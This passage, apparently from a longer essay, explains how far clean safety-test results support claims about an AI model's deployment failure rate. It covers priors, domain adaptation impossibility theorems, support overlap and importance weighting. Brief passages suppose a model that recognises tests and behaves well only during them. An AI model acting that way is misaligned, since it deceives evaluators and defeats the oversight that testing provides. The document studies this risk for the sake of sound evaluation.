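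A prior about the tested region matters less as tests accumulate. Suppose a pessimist gives a 99% probability to a p_P of 0.1% and 1% to a p_P of one in 100,000. After 10,000 clean trials, the probability of the higher rate falls from 99% to about 0.5%. This partly answers Wolpert's complaint about the 95% bound, because people with different priors about p_P will reach similar estimates. If the regions are independent, however, they will still disagree about the untested one. A developer who starts with a 0.1% probability of the fault expects a failure rate of 0.01% from that region, one who starts with 20% expects 2%, and a million clean trials elsewhere change neither estimate.

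#### Linking the two regions

Suppose the developer believes the fault would also show up occasionally in the test. A model with the fault would fail on 0.1% of tested inputs, and a model without it would fail on none. After 3,000 trials, a is about 5% and b is 1. A clean test then reduces the probability of the fault from 5% to 0.26%, and the expected failures from the untested region from 0.5% to 0.026%.

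Any doubt about the link limits how far testing can lower the expected failure rate. If the developer thinks there is a one-in-five chance that the fault would not show up in the test, clean trials can rule out only four-fifths of the original 5%. The expected failures from the region then never fall below about 0.1%, however long testing continues.

Passing every test can also be evidence that a model will fail more often in later use. If the fault is that a model recognises tests and behaves well only during them, a model with the fault always passes. If half of the models without it would fail at least one test through ordinary mistakes, a clean result raises the probability of the fault from 5% to 9.5% and nearly doubles the expected failures in later use.

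The clean trials all come from one region, so the developer can't learn from them which link between the regions is right. Knowledge of how the system works could help, as with the parity functions that 20 tests could settle. So could a record of earlier models that people observed in both regions. If models with clean tests rarely failed in long software sessions, the next one may rarely fail there too. But this is another induction, from old models to a new one, and it needs its own assumption.

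Drawing on the philosophers Elliott Sober and Samir Okasha, Sterkenburg and Grünwald say that every inductive inference needs an assumption, though not necessarily the same one. Trying to justify each assumption leads to a regress instead of Hume's circle. Okasha finds the regress less troubling than the circle, but Sterkenburg and Grünwald doubt that this settles the matter. The regress is at least easier for developers to work with, because they can check whether earlier models that passed chat tests went on to fail in long software sessions, whereas nobody can check whether the future will resemble the past in general.

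Testing the region directly is usually better. A model that fails half the time there has only a one in 32 chance of passing five random trials, so five passes reduce the expected failures from 0.5% to 0.016%. The 3,000 clean trials in the other region did not reduce them that far, even when the developer fully trusted the link. The developer can run those five trials only if they know the region exists and can draw inputs from it.

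## Impossibility theorems for domain adaptation

A developer's log of real conversations can include kinds of inputs that the safety test missed. Grading the model's response to every input may cost too much, but even ungraded inputs show what people ask for. Machine-learning theorists call this problem domain adaptation, which means using labelled data from one distribution to make or assess predictions on another. They have proved that, without a further assumption connecting the tests to the real inputs, any quantity of graded tests and ungraded real inputs can be consistent with a deployment failure rate anywhere from 0 to 100%.

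### The formal problem

In domain adaptation, a learner receives labelled inputs from a source distribution and unlabelled inputs from a target distribution. It produces a classifier, a rule that assigns one of two labels to every input. The classifier's error is the share of target inputs it labels wrongly. For example, a company might build a spam filter from one person's labelled email and use it on someone else's.

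For a safety test, the source is the test distribution P, the target is the deployment distribution Q, and the label records whether the model's response was acceptable. The learner is anyone who uses test results to predict which real inputs will cause failures. To keep the examples simple, we assume the model always gives the same response to a given input, so f(x) is 0 or 1.

*Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) examines three assumptions that might make such adaptation possible. Two of them depend on a class H of classifiers, such as all rules that predict failure below some prompt length and success above it.

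- Covariate shift: the mix of inputs changes, but the label probabilities for each given input stay the same. This holds automatically for a fixed model and a fixed grading standard, because releasing the model doesn't change f.
- Small divergence: take every region of inputs on which two classifiers in H disagree, and compare its probability under P and under Q. The divergence, d, is the largest difference. (The 2010 paper doubles this number, which makes no difference here.)
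- Small joint error: some single classifier in H does well on both distributions. The joint error, λ, is the smallest sum of source error and target error that any classifier in H achieves.

Small divergence and small joint error are enough together. Ben-David (2012), in *Theoretical Analysis of Domain Adaptation*, gives the bound for any classifier h in H:

target error of h ≤ source error of h + d + λ.

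The proof compares h with h*, the classifier that achieves the joint error.

1. On a target input, h can be wrong only if h* is wrong or the two disagree.
2. They disagree on at most d more of the target than of the source.
3. They can disagree on a source input only if one of them is wrong there.

Adding these up gives the bound. It applies directly to failure rates if H includes the rule "the model never fails", because that rule is wrong exactly when the model does fail. Its source error is p_P and its target error is p_Q, so

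p_Q ≤ p_P + d + λ.

If p_P is 0.1%, d is 2% and λ is 1%, the deployment failure rate is at most 3.1%. Almost all of that comes from d and λ, so this bound is a poor way to show that failures are rare. The developer can estimate d from ungraded inputs. But λ depends on how the model behaves in real use, and Redko, Morvant and colleagues (2020) say in *A Survey on Domain Adaptation Theory* that measuring it usually takes at least some labelled target data.

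### Test inputs and real inputs that alternate

A developer who shows that test inputs and real inputs look alike may still need λ. Ben-David and colleagues give a simple example. They place inputs on a line from 0 to 1, at multiples of a small number ξ. The source is uniform over the odd multiples (ξ, 3ξ, 5ξ and so on), which all have label 0. The target is uniform over the even multiples (0, 2ξ, 4ξ and so on), which all have label 1. H contains the cut-off rules, which assign label 1 below some point and label 0 above it.

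Suppose there are k source inputs and k target inputs. Since they alternate, any interval contains at most one more of one kind than of the other, so d is 1/k. A cut-off between 0 and ξ gets every source input right but only one of the k target inputs, for a joint error of 1 - 1/k. Raising the cut-off doesn't help, because it passes a source input, which it gets wrong, before it reaches the next target input.

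Now suppose the position on the line is the length of a prompt in characters. Real prompts have even lengths from 2 to 1,000, test prompts have odd lengths from 3 to 1,001, and all lengths of each kind are equally common. The model responds acceptably to every odd-length prompt and fails on every even-length one. With k = 500, d is 0.2% and λ is 99.8%. The model passes every test and fails in every real use, even though a rule that used a range of lengths to tell test prompts from real ones would be right at most 50.1% of the time on an equal mix.

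Covariate shift holds in this example, since the model treats each prompt the same way in the test and in use. The bound also holds. For the rule "the model never fails", it gives 0 + 0.2% + 99.8% = 100%, which is the true deployment failure rate.

Two prompt distributions count as similar if the classifiers in H can barely tell them apart, but the model may respond to features that those classifiers ignore. These features need not be as contrived as whether a prompt has an odd number of characters. A developer might match test prompts to real ones by topic and length, and find a tiny divergence for classifiers that use only those two features. If the model fails when users are rude, and the test set contains no rude prompts, the tiny divergence doesn't show that the model is safe in real use.

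Adding a rule that predicts failure on even-length prompts would make the class rich enough to expose the difference between the test and real use. This lowers λ from 99.8% to 0 but raises d from 0.2% to 100%. To keep both terms small, a developer therefore needs a class whose rules can describe the model's failures but cannot be used to distinguish the test from real use.

### The two necessity theorems

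Ben-David and colleagues prove that covariate shift can't replace either of the other assumptions. Even with covariate shift and an arbitrarily small d, there are distributions for which every learner can have a target error of at least 1/2 with probability at least 1/2. The same holds for covariate shift and an arbitrarily small λ. In both theorems, the distributions don't depend on how many labelled source inputs and unlabelled target inputs the learner receives, though the worst labelling may depend on the learner and the sample sizes.

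The theorem about small d requires H to be simple, meaning that its VC dimension is small relative to the number of possible inputs. The VC dimension is the largest number of inputs that classifiers in H can label in every possible combination. It is 1 for cut-off rules, and any finite VC dimension is small enough if there are infinitely many possible inputs. The theorem about small λ requires H to behave somewhat like the cut-off rules on part of the input space.

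The proof for small d uses the alternating prompts and two models. Both models pass on every odd-length prompt. On even-length prompts, one always fails and the other always passes. A learner gets the same graded tests and the same ungraded real prompts for both models, so it cannot tell which model produced the results. Any prediction about a real prompt is right for one model and wrong for the other, so the learner's errors for the two models add up to 1, and for every possible sample at least one of those errors is 1/2 or more. Therefore, for at least one of the models, the learner's error is at least 1/2 with probability at least 1/2.

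Even a tester who only wants the failure rate p_Q can't estimate it reliably for the same two models. It is 100% for one and 0% for the other, so any estimate is off by at least 50 percentage points, on average, for at least one of them. Unlike Srivastava's bound for passive testers, this minimum error doesn't shrink as the test grows, and it holds even for a tester who knows Q perfectly.

Ben-David and colleagues point out that overlap between the two distributions wouldn't remove the difficulty if it were slight enough.

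### Reweighting can help or harm

The theorem about small λ developed from two examples about reweighting, which means giving more weight to the test inputs that resemble real use. Reweighting can also estimate failure rates, but here the learner uses it to choose a classifier.

Suppose each input has a difficulty score between 0 and 1. Test inputs are spread evenly over the whole range, but all real inputs score above 0.99. In the test, the model fails on inputs that score between 0.97 and 0.99 and passes on the rest, including those above 0.99. The learner may choose any cut-off and must predict success below it and failure above it.

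Without reweighting, the best cut-off is 0.97, which misclassifies only the 1% of test inputs above 0.99. Predicting success everywhere would misclassify 2%. The learner therefore predicts that the model will fail on every real input. With reweighting, only the test inputs above 0.99 count, and the model passed on all of those, so the learner predicts that it will pass on every real input.

Reweighting lowers the target error from 100% to 0% if the model passes on every real input, and raises it from 0% to 100% if the model fails on every real input. The learner has the same graded tests and the same ungraded real inputs in both cases. The divergence is 99% in both, and λ is 2% in one and 1% in the other, so the learner cannot use the divergence or λ to decide whether to reweight.

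The harmful case as described violates the covariate shift assumption, because the model passes on test inputs that score above 0.99 and fails on real inputs with the same scores. Ben-David and colleagues fix this in their proof by alternating test inputs and real inputs within the top 1%, as with the odd and even prompts. No input then occurs in both distributions, so covariate shift holds whatever the model does in real use.

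"Impossibility theorems for domain adaptation" concludes that the covariate shift assumption is "in a sense irrelevant" in this setting, because it can't replace a small d or a small λ and is redundant when both are small. The paper also warns that the assumption constrains little when inputs rarely recur. If no exact input appears in both samples, any pattern of labels is consistent with covariate shift. This applies to conversations with a language model, since two long ones are almost never identical.

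### How much data would be enough

The examples so far put real inputs where the test has little or no probability. Ben-David and Urner (2012), in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, show that the problem can remain hard even when every real input has a fair chance of appearing in the test. They assume all of the following:

- Covariate shift holds.
- No input is more than twice as probable in the target as in the source, so the likelihood ratio w(x) is at most 2.
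- H contains only two classifiers, "always 1" and "always 0", and the divergence for this class is zero.
- One of the two classifiers is perfect on the target.

A single labelled target input would tell the learner which classifier to use. Without one, let s be the number of labelled source inputs, t the number of unlabelled target inputs and N the number of possible inputs. Let ε be the error the learner will accept and δ the acceptable probability of exceeding it, with ε + δ below 1/2. No algorithm can meet this standard in every such case if

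s + t < √((1 - 2(ε + δ))N).

If ε and δ are both 10% and there are a million possible inputs, the learner needs at least 775 inputs in total. For inputs of ten tokens, of which there are 10^50, it needs about 8 × 10^24. This number grows without limit as N, the number of possible inputs, increases.

An example shows where the square root comes from. A model fails on a random half of all possible inputs, and the test samples all inputs evenly. Real use comes entirely from the failing half or entirely from the other half. About half the tests fail either way, and the log of real inputs doesn't show which half they came from. The tester can find out only when a logged input exactly matches a tested one. Each pair of a test input and a logged input has a one-in-N chance of matching, so s tests and t logged inputs yield st/N matches on average. With a million possible inputs, 500 tests and 500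 logged inputs yield an average of 0.25 matches.

The expected number of matches depends on the number of graded tests multiplied by the number of logged prompts, so the tester can make up for a shortage of tests with a larger log. For example, 20 tests and 50,000 logged prompts yield one match on average. Ben-David and Urner prove a similar, more general result. In some settings, most of the required inputs can be unlabelled target inputs, and the number of labelled source inputs falls to roughly what ordinary learning needs.

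A limit on w(x) is still useful when a test shows few failures. If no input is more than twice as probable in use as in the test, p_Q is at most twice p_P. This bound is an uninformative 100% when p_P is 50%, as in the example, but it is 0.2% when p_P is 0.1%. The limit is hard to confirm, however. Ben-David warns that learning the ratio for individual inputs may take unrealistically large samples.

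#### Assuming that similar inputs get similar labels

Redko and colleagues report that Ben-David and Urner proved a comparable lower bound that holds even if the model is assumed to behave similarly on similar inputs. If each input is described by D features between 0 and 1, and inputs with different labels are always at least 1/L apart, (L + 1)^D replaces N in the formula. With L = 3 and the same tolerances, 20 features require about 800,000 inputs and 100 features about 10^30.

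Positive results can be just as demanding. Ben-David gives a guarantee for the nearest-neighbour method, which gives each real input the label of the most similar test input. The method needs no target inputs. But with only ten features, L = 3 and w(x) at most 2, the guarantee requires about 5 × 10^31 graded tests to bring the expected error down to 10%.

#### When source data cannot replace target inputs

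Sometimes no amount of source data is enough. Redko and colleagues describe a theorem by Ben-David, Shalev-Shwartz and Urner in which the learner must choose a half-space, a rule that assigns one label to each side of a straight boundary. Three inputs lie in a line. The outer two have label 1 and the middle one has label 0. No straight boundary gets all three right, but a boundary can get the middle input and either outer one right.

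The source distribution gives each of three inputs a probability of one third. The target distribution gives the middle input and one of the outer inputs a probability of one half each. A learner that sees no target inputs can't determine which outer input to get right, and a wrong choice gives a target error of 50%. More labelled source inputs don't help, because the learner already has all three labels.

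This theorem depends on the restriction to half-spaces, since a learner who could memorise three labels would make no errors.

### A fixed classifier and an unknown shift

Most of these theorems concern learners who are building a classifier, whereas a safety tester assesses a system that already exists. Garg and colleagues study that problem directly. Their Proposition 1 is the result mentioned earlier, that an arbitrary classifier's target accuracy is identifiable only if some assumption settles the label probabilities for the target inputs. (Identifiable means that unlimited data would reveal it.)

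The converse holds because anyone who knows the label probabilities can calculate the accuracy. To prove the result, suppose that two different sets of label probabilities fit everything the tester knows. Take a classifier that, wherever the two sets differ, predicts a label that is less probable under the first than under the second. This classifier makes more errors if the first set is true than if the second is, so its accuracy is not identifiable.

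The word "arbitrary" matters because the proof chooses a classifier to suit the disagreement, and a particular classifier might have the same accuracy under both sets. A safety tester needs only the average of f over real use, but that average can also be undetermined when f is unknown on part of that use, as with the untested Welsh requests.

It follows that, without assumptions about the classifier, no method of estimating accuracy works for every kind of shift (Corollary 1). Garg and colleagues illustrate this by comparing covariate shift with label shift. Under label shift, the proportions of the labels change, but the inputs with each label look the same as before. For example, a doctor who diagnoses flu from symptoms faces label shift if flu becomes more common while its symptoms stay the same.

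Their example uses two overlapping bell curves, but a filter that blocks any request containing a certain keyword shows the same thing with simpler arithmetic. In the test, 10% of requests are harmful. The keyword appears in 80% of the harmful requests and 10% of the harmless ones, so 17% of all requests contain it. In real use, 31% of requests contain it, and none of the requests are labelled. The task is to estimate how often a harmful request gets through in real use.

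Under label shift, harmful requests still contain the keyword 80% of the time and harmless ones 10%. If the share of harmful requests is now u, then

0.8u + 0.1(1 - u) = 0.31,

which gives u = 30%. The filter misses a fifth of those, so 6% of all requests are harmful and get through.

Under covariate shift, a request without the keyword is as likely to be harmful in real use as it was in the test. In the test, 83% of requests lacked the keyword, and 2% of all requests lacked it and were harmful, so about 2.4% of requests without the keyword were harmful. In real use, 69% of requests lack the keyword, so about 1.7% of all requests are harmful and get through.

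| | Label shift | Covariate shift |
|---|---|---|
| What stays the same | How often harmful and harmless requests contain the keyword | How often requests with and without the keyword are harmful |
| Harmful requests that get through, as a share of all requests | 6% | 1.7% |

The two answers come from the same data but differ by a factor of about 3.6. If a new group of malicious users arrived and wrote like the old ones, label shift would be the better assumption. If a news story made the keyword more common in every kind of request, both assumptions might fail.

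The example also shows why covariate shift isn't a safe assumption in practice, even for a fixed model. The assumption holds automatically when x is the complete input, but complete inputs rarely recur, so testers group them by a few features, such as the presence of a keyword. The failure rate within a group can then change when the mix of inputs in it changes. Garg and colleagues note that a summary of the input is good enough if it contains all the information needed to predict the label.

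Other work obtains definite answers by making assumptions. *Beyond the Training Distribution* (2026) assumes covariate shift and other standard conditions to identify a model's target error before deployment, even when only selected source cases have labels. *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift* (2026) assumes that within each group of people the share of positive cases may change, but the classifier's true-positive and false-positive rates do not. The target error then follows from labelled source data and unlabelled target data.

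Garg and colleagues also offer a practical method for estimating target error. They choose a confidence threshold so that the share of source inputs below it equals the classifier's source error rate, then estimate the target error as the share of target inputs below the same threshold. On a range of image and text datasets, their estimates were two to four times as accurate as those from earlier methods. The method relies on confidence being related to errors in much the same way after the shift, and they acknowledge that it must fail for some shifts, as their corollary implies for any method.

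### Which results apply to safety tests

Proposition 1 and Corollary 1 apply directly, since a safety tester also has a fixed system and doesn't know the grades its responses would get in real use. The two theorems of Ben-David and colleagues are formally about learners, but their constructions also apply directly, because in each one the model either fails on every real input or passes on every one.

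Ben-David and Urner's lower bound is less relevant to a test with almost no failures, because their limit on w(x) would then bound p_Q tightly. It matters more for harder tests, where a model fails often and the developer wants to know whether real users will send the prompts it fails on. The half-space theorem applies only by analogy, because safety testers don't have to summarise a model's behaviour with a straight boundary.

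Safety testing also differs from domain adaptation in two practical ways. First, a developer who has real inputs can run the model on them and grade the responses, which labels the target data. The theorems assume that the target data are unlabelled, so they show what a developer loses by not grading. Second, before release, nobody has inputs from the period the claim covers, only logs of past use.

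### What later theory adds

Later work measures how much labelled target data helps. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (Han, Qu and colleagues, 2026) studies classifiers that return a set of several possible labels when the prediction is uncertain. The goal is for the set to contain the correct label at least, say, 90% of the time for every class. Returning every label always meets this goal but is useless, much like a failure-rate bound of 100%.

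Han and colleagues prove that labelled source data and unlimited unlabelled target inputs can be consistent with two different targets. Any rule that is reliable for both must return unnecessarily large sets for one of them. The result assumes an unrestricted shift, and they stress that it doesn't rule out guarantees under covariate shift, label shift or a limit on how far the distributions differ.

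Their remedy is to label some target inputs. For ten classes, 90% coverage and 95% confidence, their procedure needs at least 57 labelled inputs per class before it can exclude any label using that label's own threshold. This is the smallest m for which 0.9^m is below 0.25%, the error allowance for each class. The calculation is close to the one behind the rule of three. Halving the error in a threshold takes four times as many labels.

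Impossibility theorems describe worst cases, but Dong, Liu and Mao (2025) study the average difficulty of the problem in *On the Hardness of Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*. They assign a prior probability to each combination of source, target and labelling rule, then measure how uncertain the target labels remain after the learner has seen the data. They prove that no learner's average error can fall below a minimum set by this uncertainty. For instance, if an input still has a 30% chance of failure given everything observed, any prediction about it has at least a 30% chance of being wrong. With unlimited data, the only remaining uncertainty is about inputs outside the source's support, as it was for the Bayesian developer whose test missed 20% of deployment.

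Most of this theory takes the class of classifiers as given. Hanneke, Kpotufe and Mahdaviyeh (2023) point out in *Limits of Model Selection under Transfer Learning* that in practice people also choose the class. Other theorists have developed algorithms that check whether the source and target samples are close enough, and give a guarantee only if they are.

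## Support overlap between test inputs and real use

If testers know how the mix of inputs in a test differs from the mix in real use, they can correct for the difference by weighting the test results. This works only if every kind of input that people send had some chance of appearing in the test. Statisticians call this condition support overlap, because the support of a distribution is the set of inputs that have a positive probability under it.

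### Reweighting the results

The likelihood ratio w(x) is Q(x)/P(x), so Q(x) equals P(x)w(x) wherever P(x) is above zero. Substituting this into the definition of the deployment failure rate gives

p_Q = Σ Q(x) f(x) = Σ P(x) w(x) f(x) = E_P[w(x) f(x)],

where E_P means the average over the test distribution. To estimate the last expression, the tester runs the model on n inputs from P, adds up the weights of the inputs on which it failed, and divides by n. Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, study this method under its usual name and confirm that the estimate is right on average.

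The substitution fails for any input that people send but the test could never include. P(x) is zero for such an input, so computing w(x) would require dividing by zero, and the weighted average leaves out that input's failures.

Suppose a test consists of 9,000 chat questions and 1,000 tasks in which the model operates software, while real use is 60% chat and 40% software tasks.

| | Chat questions | Software tasks |
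|---|---|---|
| Share of the test | 90% | 10% |
| Share of real use | 60% | 40% |
| Weight | 2/3 | 4 |
| Failures in the test | 9 | 20 |
| Weighted failures | 6 | 80 |

The test failure rate is 29 in 10,000, or 0.29%. After weighting, the failures total 86 in 10,000, so the estimate of p_Q is 0.86%, about three times as high. The category failure rates give the same result, since 60% of 0.1% plus 40% of 2% is 0.86%. Both calculations assume that the model fails as often on each category in real use as it did in the test.

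Ben-David and colleagues found that covariate shift is insufficient for predicting errors on new inputs, while Garg and colleagues treat it as sufficient. These positions are compatible because Garg and colleagues' definition of covariate shift also requires overlap, with the target's support lying inside the source's. The example with odd and even prompt lengths fails that requirement, because no length occurs in both the test and real use.

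### When the test misses part of real use

Let u be the share of real use that lies outside the test's support, and let c be E_P[w(x) f(x)], which now covers only the remaining inputs. The model's failure rate on the uncovered inputs could be anything from 0 to 100%, so

c ≤ p_Q ≤ c + u.

More testing gives a better estimate of c but doesn't change u. In the earlier example with 3% of requests in Welsh, 3,000 clean English trials gave an upper limit of 3.1%, and three million would still give a limit just above 3%. Adding 100 clean Welsh trials to the original 3,000 lowers the limit to about 0.23%, if the tester allows a 2.5% chance of error for each language.

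Survey researchers face the same problem when people don't reply. Suppose they ask 1,000 people whether they were ill last year, 200 don't answer, and 10% of the rest say yes. The share of the 1,000 who were ill is between 8% and 28%. Manski's *Partial Identification of Probability Distributions* (2003) derives these worst-case bounds without assuming anything about the missing answers. Their width equals the share of missing answers, just as the width of the interval for p_Q equals u.

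Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, recounts that the statistician William Cochran helped propose a worst-case analysis of missing survey answers in 1954, but later decided that the errors it allowed for were too large to be useful. A developer who hopes to show a failure rate below 0.01% might also find an upper limit of 3.1% too high to be useful. The common alternative is to assume that answers are "missing at random", so that people who didn't reply resemble those who did. For the safety test, this would mean that the model fails equally often in Welsh and English. Manski points out that the data can't refute this kind of assumption. English test results would look the same whatever the failure rate in Welsh.

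Between these extremes, a developer can make assumptions of intermediate strength. *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification (2020)*, a review of the field that grew out of Manski's work, recommends reporting how much each added assumption narrows the bounds. For the Welsh example after 3,000 clean English trials, such a report might look like this:

| Assumption about Welsh requests | Upper limit on p_Q |
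|---|---|
| None | 3.1% |
| The model fails on at most 10% of them | 0.4% |
| The model fails at most twice as often as in English | 0.103% |
| The model fails as often as in English | 0.1% |

A developer could also assume that the model's behaviour changes gradually between similar inputs. In *Off-policy evaluation beyond overlap*, Khan, Saveski and Ugander (2023) use this idea to evaluate a new policy, such as a rule for choosing which news articles to show, from the records of an old policy that never took some of the same actions. They reweight the records where the two policies overlap and bound the outcomes where they don't. Assuming only that outcomes have a limited range gives Manski's bounds, and assuming that the expected outcome changes by at most L per unit of distance between cases gives narrower ones.

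In a safety test, this assumption means that f(x) is at most L times the distance from x to any input on which the model never fails. If L is 1 and Welsh requests are on average 0.1 away from such an input, they add at most 0.3% to p_Q instead of 3%. But someone has to choose L and decide how to measure the distance between two prompts. In an experiment with a standard yeast dataset, Khan and colleagues found that L values of 1 and 2 were probably too small, because their fitted model broke those limits in larger samples. Values from 3 to 5 passed the same check. But when L is 5, a difference of 0.2 in a single feature, on a scale from 0 to 1, allows the expected outcome to change from 0 to 1. The check also covers only the region where the policies overlap, and the outcome might change faster outside it.

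### When overlap exists but the weights are large

An input with a tiny probability in the test still satisfies the definition of overlap. Suppose long coding sessions make up 0.1% of a test but half of real use. Each long session then has a weight of 500, and every other input about 0.5. A test of 10,000 inputs will include about ten long sessions, and a single failure among them raises the estimate of p_Q by five percentage points.

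The usual measure of this problem is the effective sample size,

n_eff = (Σ w_i)² / Σ w_i²,

where w_i is the weight of the i-th test input. The formula comes from comparing two averages. If individual results are independent and all have variance σ², their weighted average has variance σ² Σ w_i² / (Σ w_i)². A plain average of n_eff results would have the same variance. Here the weights add up to 10,000 and their squares to about 2.5 million, so n_eff is about 40. For estimating p_Q, the 10,000 tests are worth roughly 40 random draws from real use.

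Elvira, Martino and Robert (2018), in *Rethinking the Effective Sample Size*, criticise the formula because it uses only the weights and ignores the quantity being estimated. This matters when a test has no failures. Putting the effective sample size of 40 into the zero-failure formula gives an upper bound of 7.2%. That is too low, because ten long sessions without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of 26% in such sessions, which would make p_Q 13%.

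The formula can also fail to reveal the problem. A test of 500 inputs has a 61% chance of including no long sessions. All 500 weights are then equal and n_eff is 500, the highest possible value, even though half of real use is missing from the sample. A tester who knows the weights can detect this by calculating their average, which should be close to 1 but is 0.5.

Chatterjee and Diaconis prove that this average is likely to fall well short of 1 when the sample is too small. In many large problems, the number of tests needed is roughly

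exp(Σ Q(x) ln w(x)).

The sum inside the brackets, called the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far real use differs from the test. Many small differences can quickly make it large. Suppose each of 100 independent yes-or-no features is present in 50% of test inputs and 70% of real ones. The formula then gives about 3,700 tests, or about 50 billion if there are 300 such features. These figures are accurate to an order of magnitude at best, but they show that a test can be far too small for reweighting even when any real input could have appeared in it.

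A mismatch between test inputs and real use can also let testers estimate a rare failure rate with fewer inputs. Suppose one in 1,000 real requests is hard, and the model fails on 1% of those and on nothing else, so p_Q is one in 100,000. A tester who draws requests at random from real use would need about 100,000 of them to see one failure. If half the test inputs are hard, the tester needs only 200 on average, and each failure gets a weight of 0.002. This requires testers to know how common hard requests are and to choose hard prompts that resemble the ones users send.

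### Fine and coarse descriptions of an input

Whether two distributions overlap depends on how the tester describes the inputs. For complete inputs, the covariate shift assumption holds as long as the model, its software environment and the definition of a failure stay fixed. But complete inputs recur so rarely that u is close to 100% and the worst-case bounds are nearly useless.

If x is only the topic of a request, the test may cover every topic, but the failure rate within a topic can still differ between the test and real use. Suppose questions about doses for children make up 10% of the medical questions in a test and 40% of those in real use. If the model fails on 5% of the questions about children's doses and 0.5% of other medical questions, its failure rate on medical questions is 0.95% in the test and 2.3% in use. Weighting the test results by topic leaves the 0.95% unchanged, because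 the error comes from the mix of questions within the topic.

The tester can fix this error by recording whether each question concerns a child. Other features might matter too, such as the user's language or the length of the conversation, and each new yes-or-no feature doubles the number of possible combinations. Twenty such features give about a million combinations, and a test of 10,000 inputs can include at most 1% of them.

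Medical researchers face the same trade-off when they compare patients who received a treatment with patients who didn't. The two groups need to be comparable after adjustment for recorded characteristics, such as age and blood pressure, and recording more characteristics makes this more plausible. D'Amour, Ding and colleagues (2017) show in *Overlap in observational studies with high-dimensional covariates* that recording more also makes overlap harder to achieve, since a detailed enough record may nearly determine who received the treatment.

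These results carry over if we mix equal numbers of test inputs and real inputs and treat "real" as the treatment. Strict overlap then means that, among inputs with any given description, the share that are real lies between η and 1 - η. If η is 10%, every weight is between 1/9 and 9. This condition on individual inputs also forces the two distributions to be similar overall. With 100 independent yes-or-no features, the proportion of inputs that have a given feature can differ between the test and real use by at most 13 percentage points, averaged across features. With 10,000 features, the limit is 1.3 points. The limit need not shrink as features are added if they are strongly correlated, for example because they all depend on whether the user is a programmer.

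Strict overlap also limits how accurately anyone can tell test inputs from real ones. If η is 10%, no classifier can exceed 90% accuracy on the mixture. A developer who trains a classifier that reaches 99% on new examples therefore knows that this condition fails. The model under test may also be able to tell the two kinds of input apart.

The developer might respond by limiting the claim to the part of real use that overlaps with the test, which researchers call trimming. D'Amour and colleagues prove that the share of the mixture that satisfies the condition is at most the classifier's error rate divided by η. With 99% accuracy and η at 10%, at most a tenth of the mixture remains. The resulting failure rate would also apply only to the real use that remains after trimming, not to all real use.

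Where possible, it is better to ignore differences between test and real inputs that don't affect failures. Test prompts may contain fewer typing errors than real ones, which would help a classifier tell them apart but might not affect whether the model gives dangerous advice. Overlap is then necessary only in a summary of the input that contains everything relevant to failure. D'Amour and colleagues describe the equivalent condition for medical outcomes, which is often weaker than overlap in every recorded characteristic. To use it, the tester must know which features matter. Test results can suggest some of them, but they can't reveal the effect of a feature that never varies in the test, such as language in an all-English test.

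### What a sample of real inputs can show

Test data alone can't establish overlap because they come entirely from the test distribution P. A tester would get the same 3,000 English prompts and responses whether Welsh made up none of real use or all of it. The tester is worse off than a survey researcher, who at least knows how many people didn't reply.

A random sample of real inputs helps even if nobody grades the model's responses to them. Suppose a developer lists the kinds of request that the test covers and finds that 30 of 1,000 real requests fall outside the list. The estimate of u is 3%, with a 95% upper confidence bound of about 4%. If none of the 1,000 fall outside the list, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.3%. The worst-case limit on p_Q must then include that 0.3%, however many clean tests the developer has. Reading more real requests could lower the bound on u further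 without grading any responses.

The result of this calculation depends on how finely the list divides requests. If the list classifies them only by language, a real English request about a child's medicine counts as covered if the test includes anything in English. A more detailed list might leave a much larger share of real requests uncovered. The developer may notice new distinctions by reading the sample, but can't tell from it which of them change the failure rate. To find that out, the developer has to run the model on real inputs and grade the responses.

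Classifiers have a similar limitation. High accuracy is evidence of poor overlap, but low accuracy may only mean that the classifier is weak or sees too few features. In medical and economic studies, researchers often judge by eye whether the groups overlap, using each person's estimated probability of receiving the treatment. Lei, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Distribution-Free Assessment of Population Overlap in Observational Studies*, warn that such ad hoc checks can mislead. Ma, Sasaki and Wang (2024), in *Testing Limited Overlap*, offer a formal statistical test based on the most extreme of these probabilities. A good result is some evidence that the usual estimates will behave well, but it covers only the characteristics used to estimate the probabilities.

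Real inputs also come from a particular period. If a developer gives a chat model control of a web browser next month, web page text will become part of its input. Logs from before the change may contain nothing similar, so even with a perfect record of past use, the developer would estimate the uncovered share at zero when it is about to rise.

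## How the bound grows when usage may shift

Nobody can sample next month's inputs, but a developer might assume that they will differ from the test inputs by at most a certain amount. Any such assumption converts an upper limit on the test failure rate, p_P, into an upper limit on the deployment failure rate, p_Q. The limit on p_Q depends heavily on how the developer measures the difference. After 30,000 tests without a failure, four standard measures, each set to a value that looks modest, give limits from 0.1% to 16%.

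### Four limits on the shift

In all four derivations, the model is fixed and x is the complete input, so f is the same in testing and in use.

The simplest assumption is that no input is more than W times as probable in use as in the test. Every w(x) in the formula p_Q = Σ P(x) w(x) f(x) is then at most W, so

p_Q ≤ W p_P.

W is infinite if people send even one input that the test could never include.

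Total variation distance, TV, is the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q give to any set of inputs. The set with the largest difference contains every input that is more probable in use than in the test. The gap between the two failure rates is

p_Q - p_P = Σ (Q(x) - P(x)) f(x).

Since f(x) lies between 0 and 1, this sum is greatest when the model always fails on the inputs in that set and never fails on any others. It then equals TV, and so

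p_Q ≤ p_P + TV.

This resembles the domain adaptation bound p_P + d + λ, but it has no λ because TV covers every set of inputs, not only those that a chosen class of classifiers can pick out.

The chi-squared divergence, χ², is the average of (w(x) - 1)² over the test distribution. Because w(x) - 1 itself averages to zero, we can subtract the constant p_P from f(x) without changing the gap:

p_Q - p_P = E_P[(w(x) - 1)(f(x) - p_P)].

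By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average of a product is at most the square root of the product of the average squares. The average of (w(x) - 1)² is χ². The average of (f(x) - p_P)² is at most p_P(1 - p_P), because f(x)² never exceeds f(x). Therefore

p_Q ≤ p_P + √(χ² p_P(1 - p_P)).

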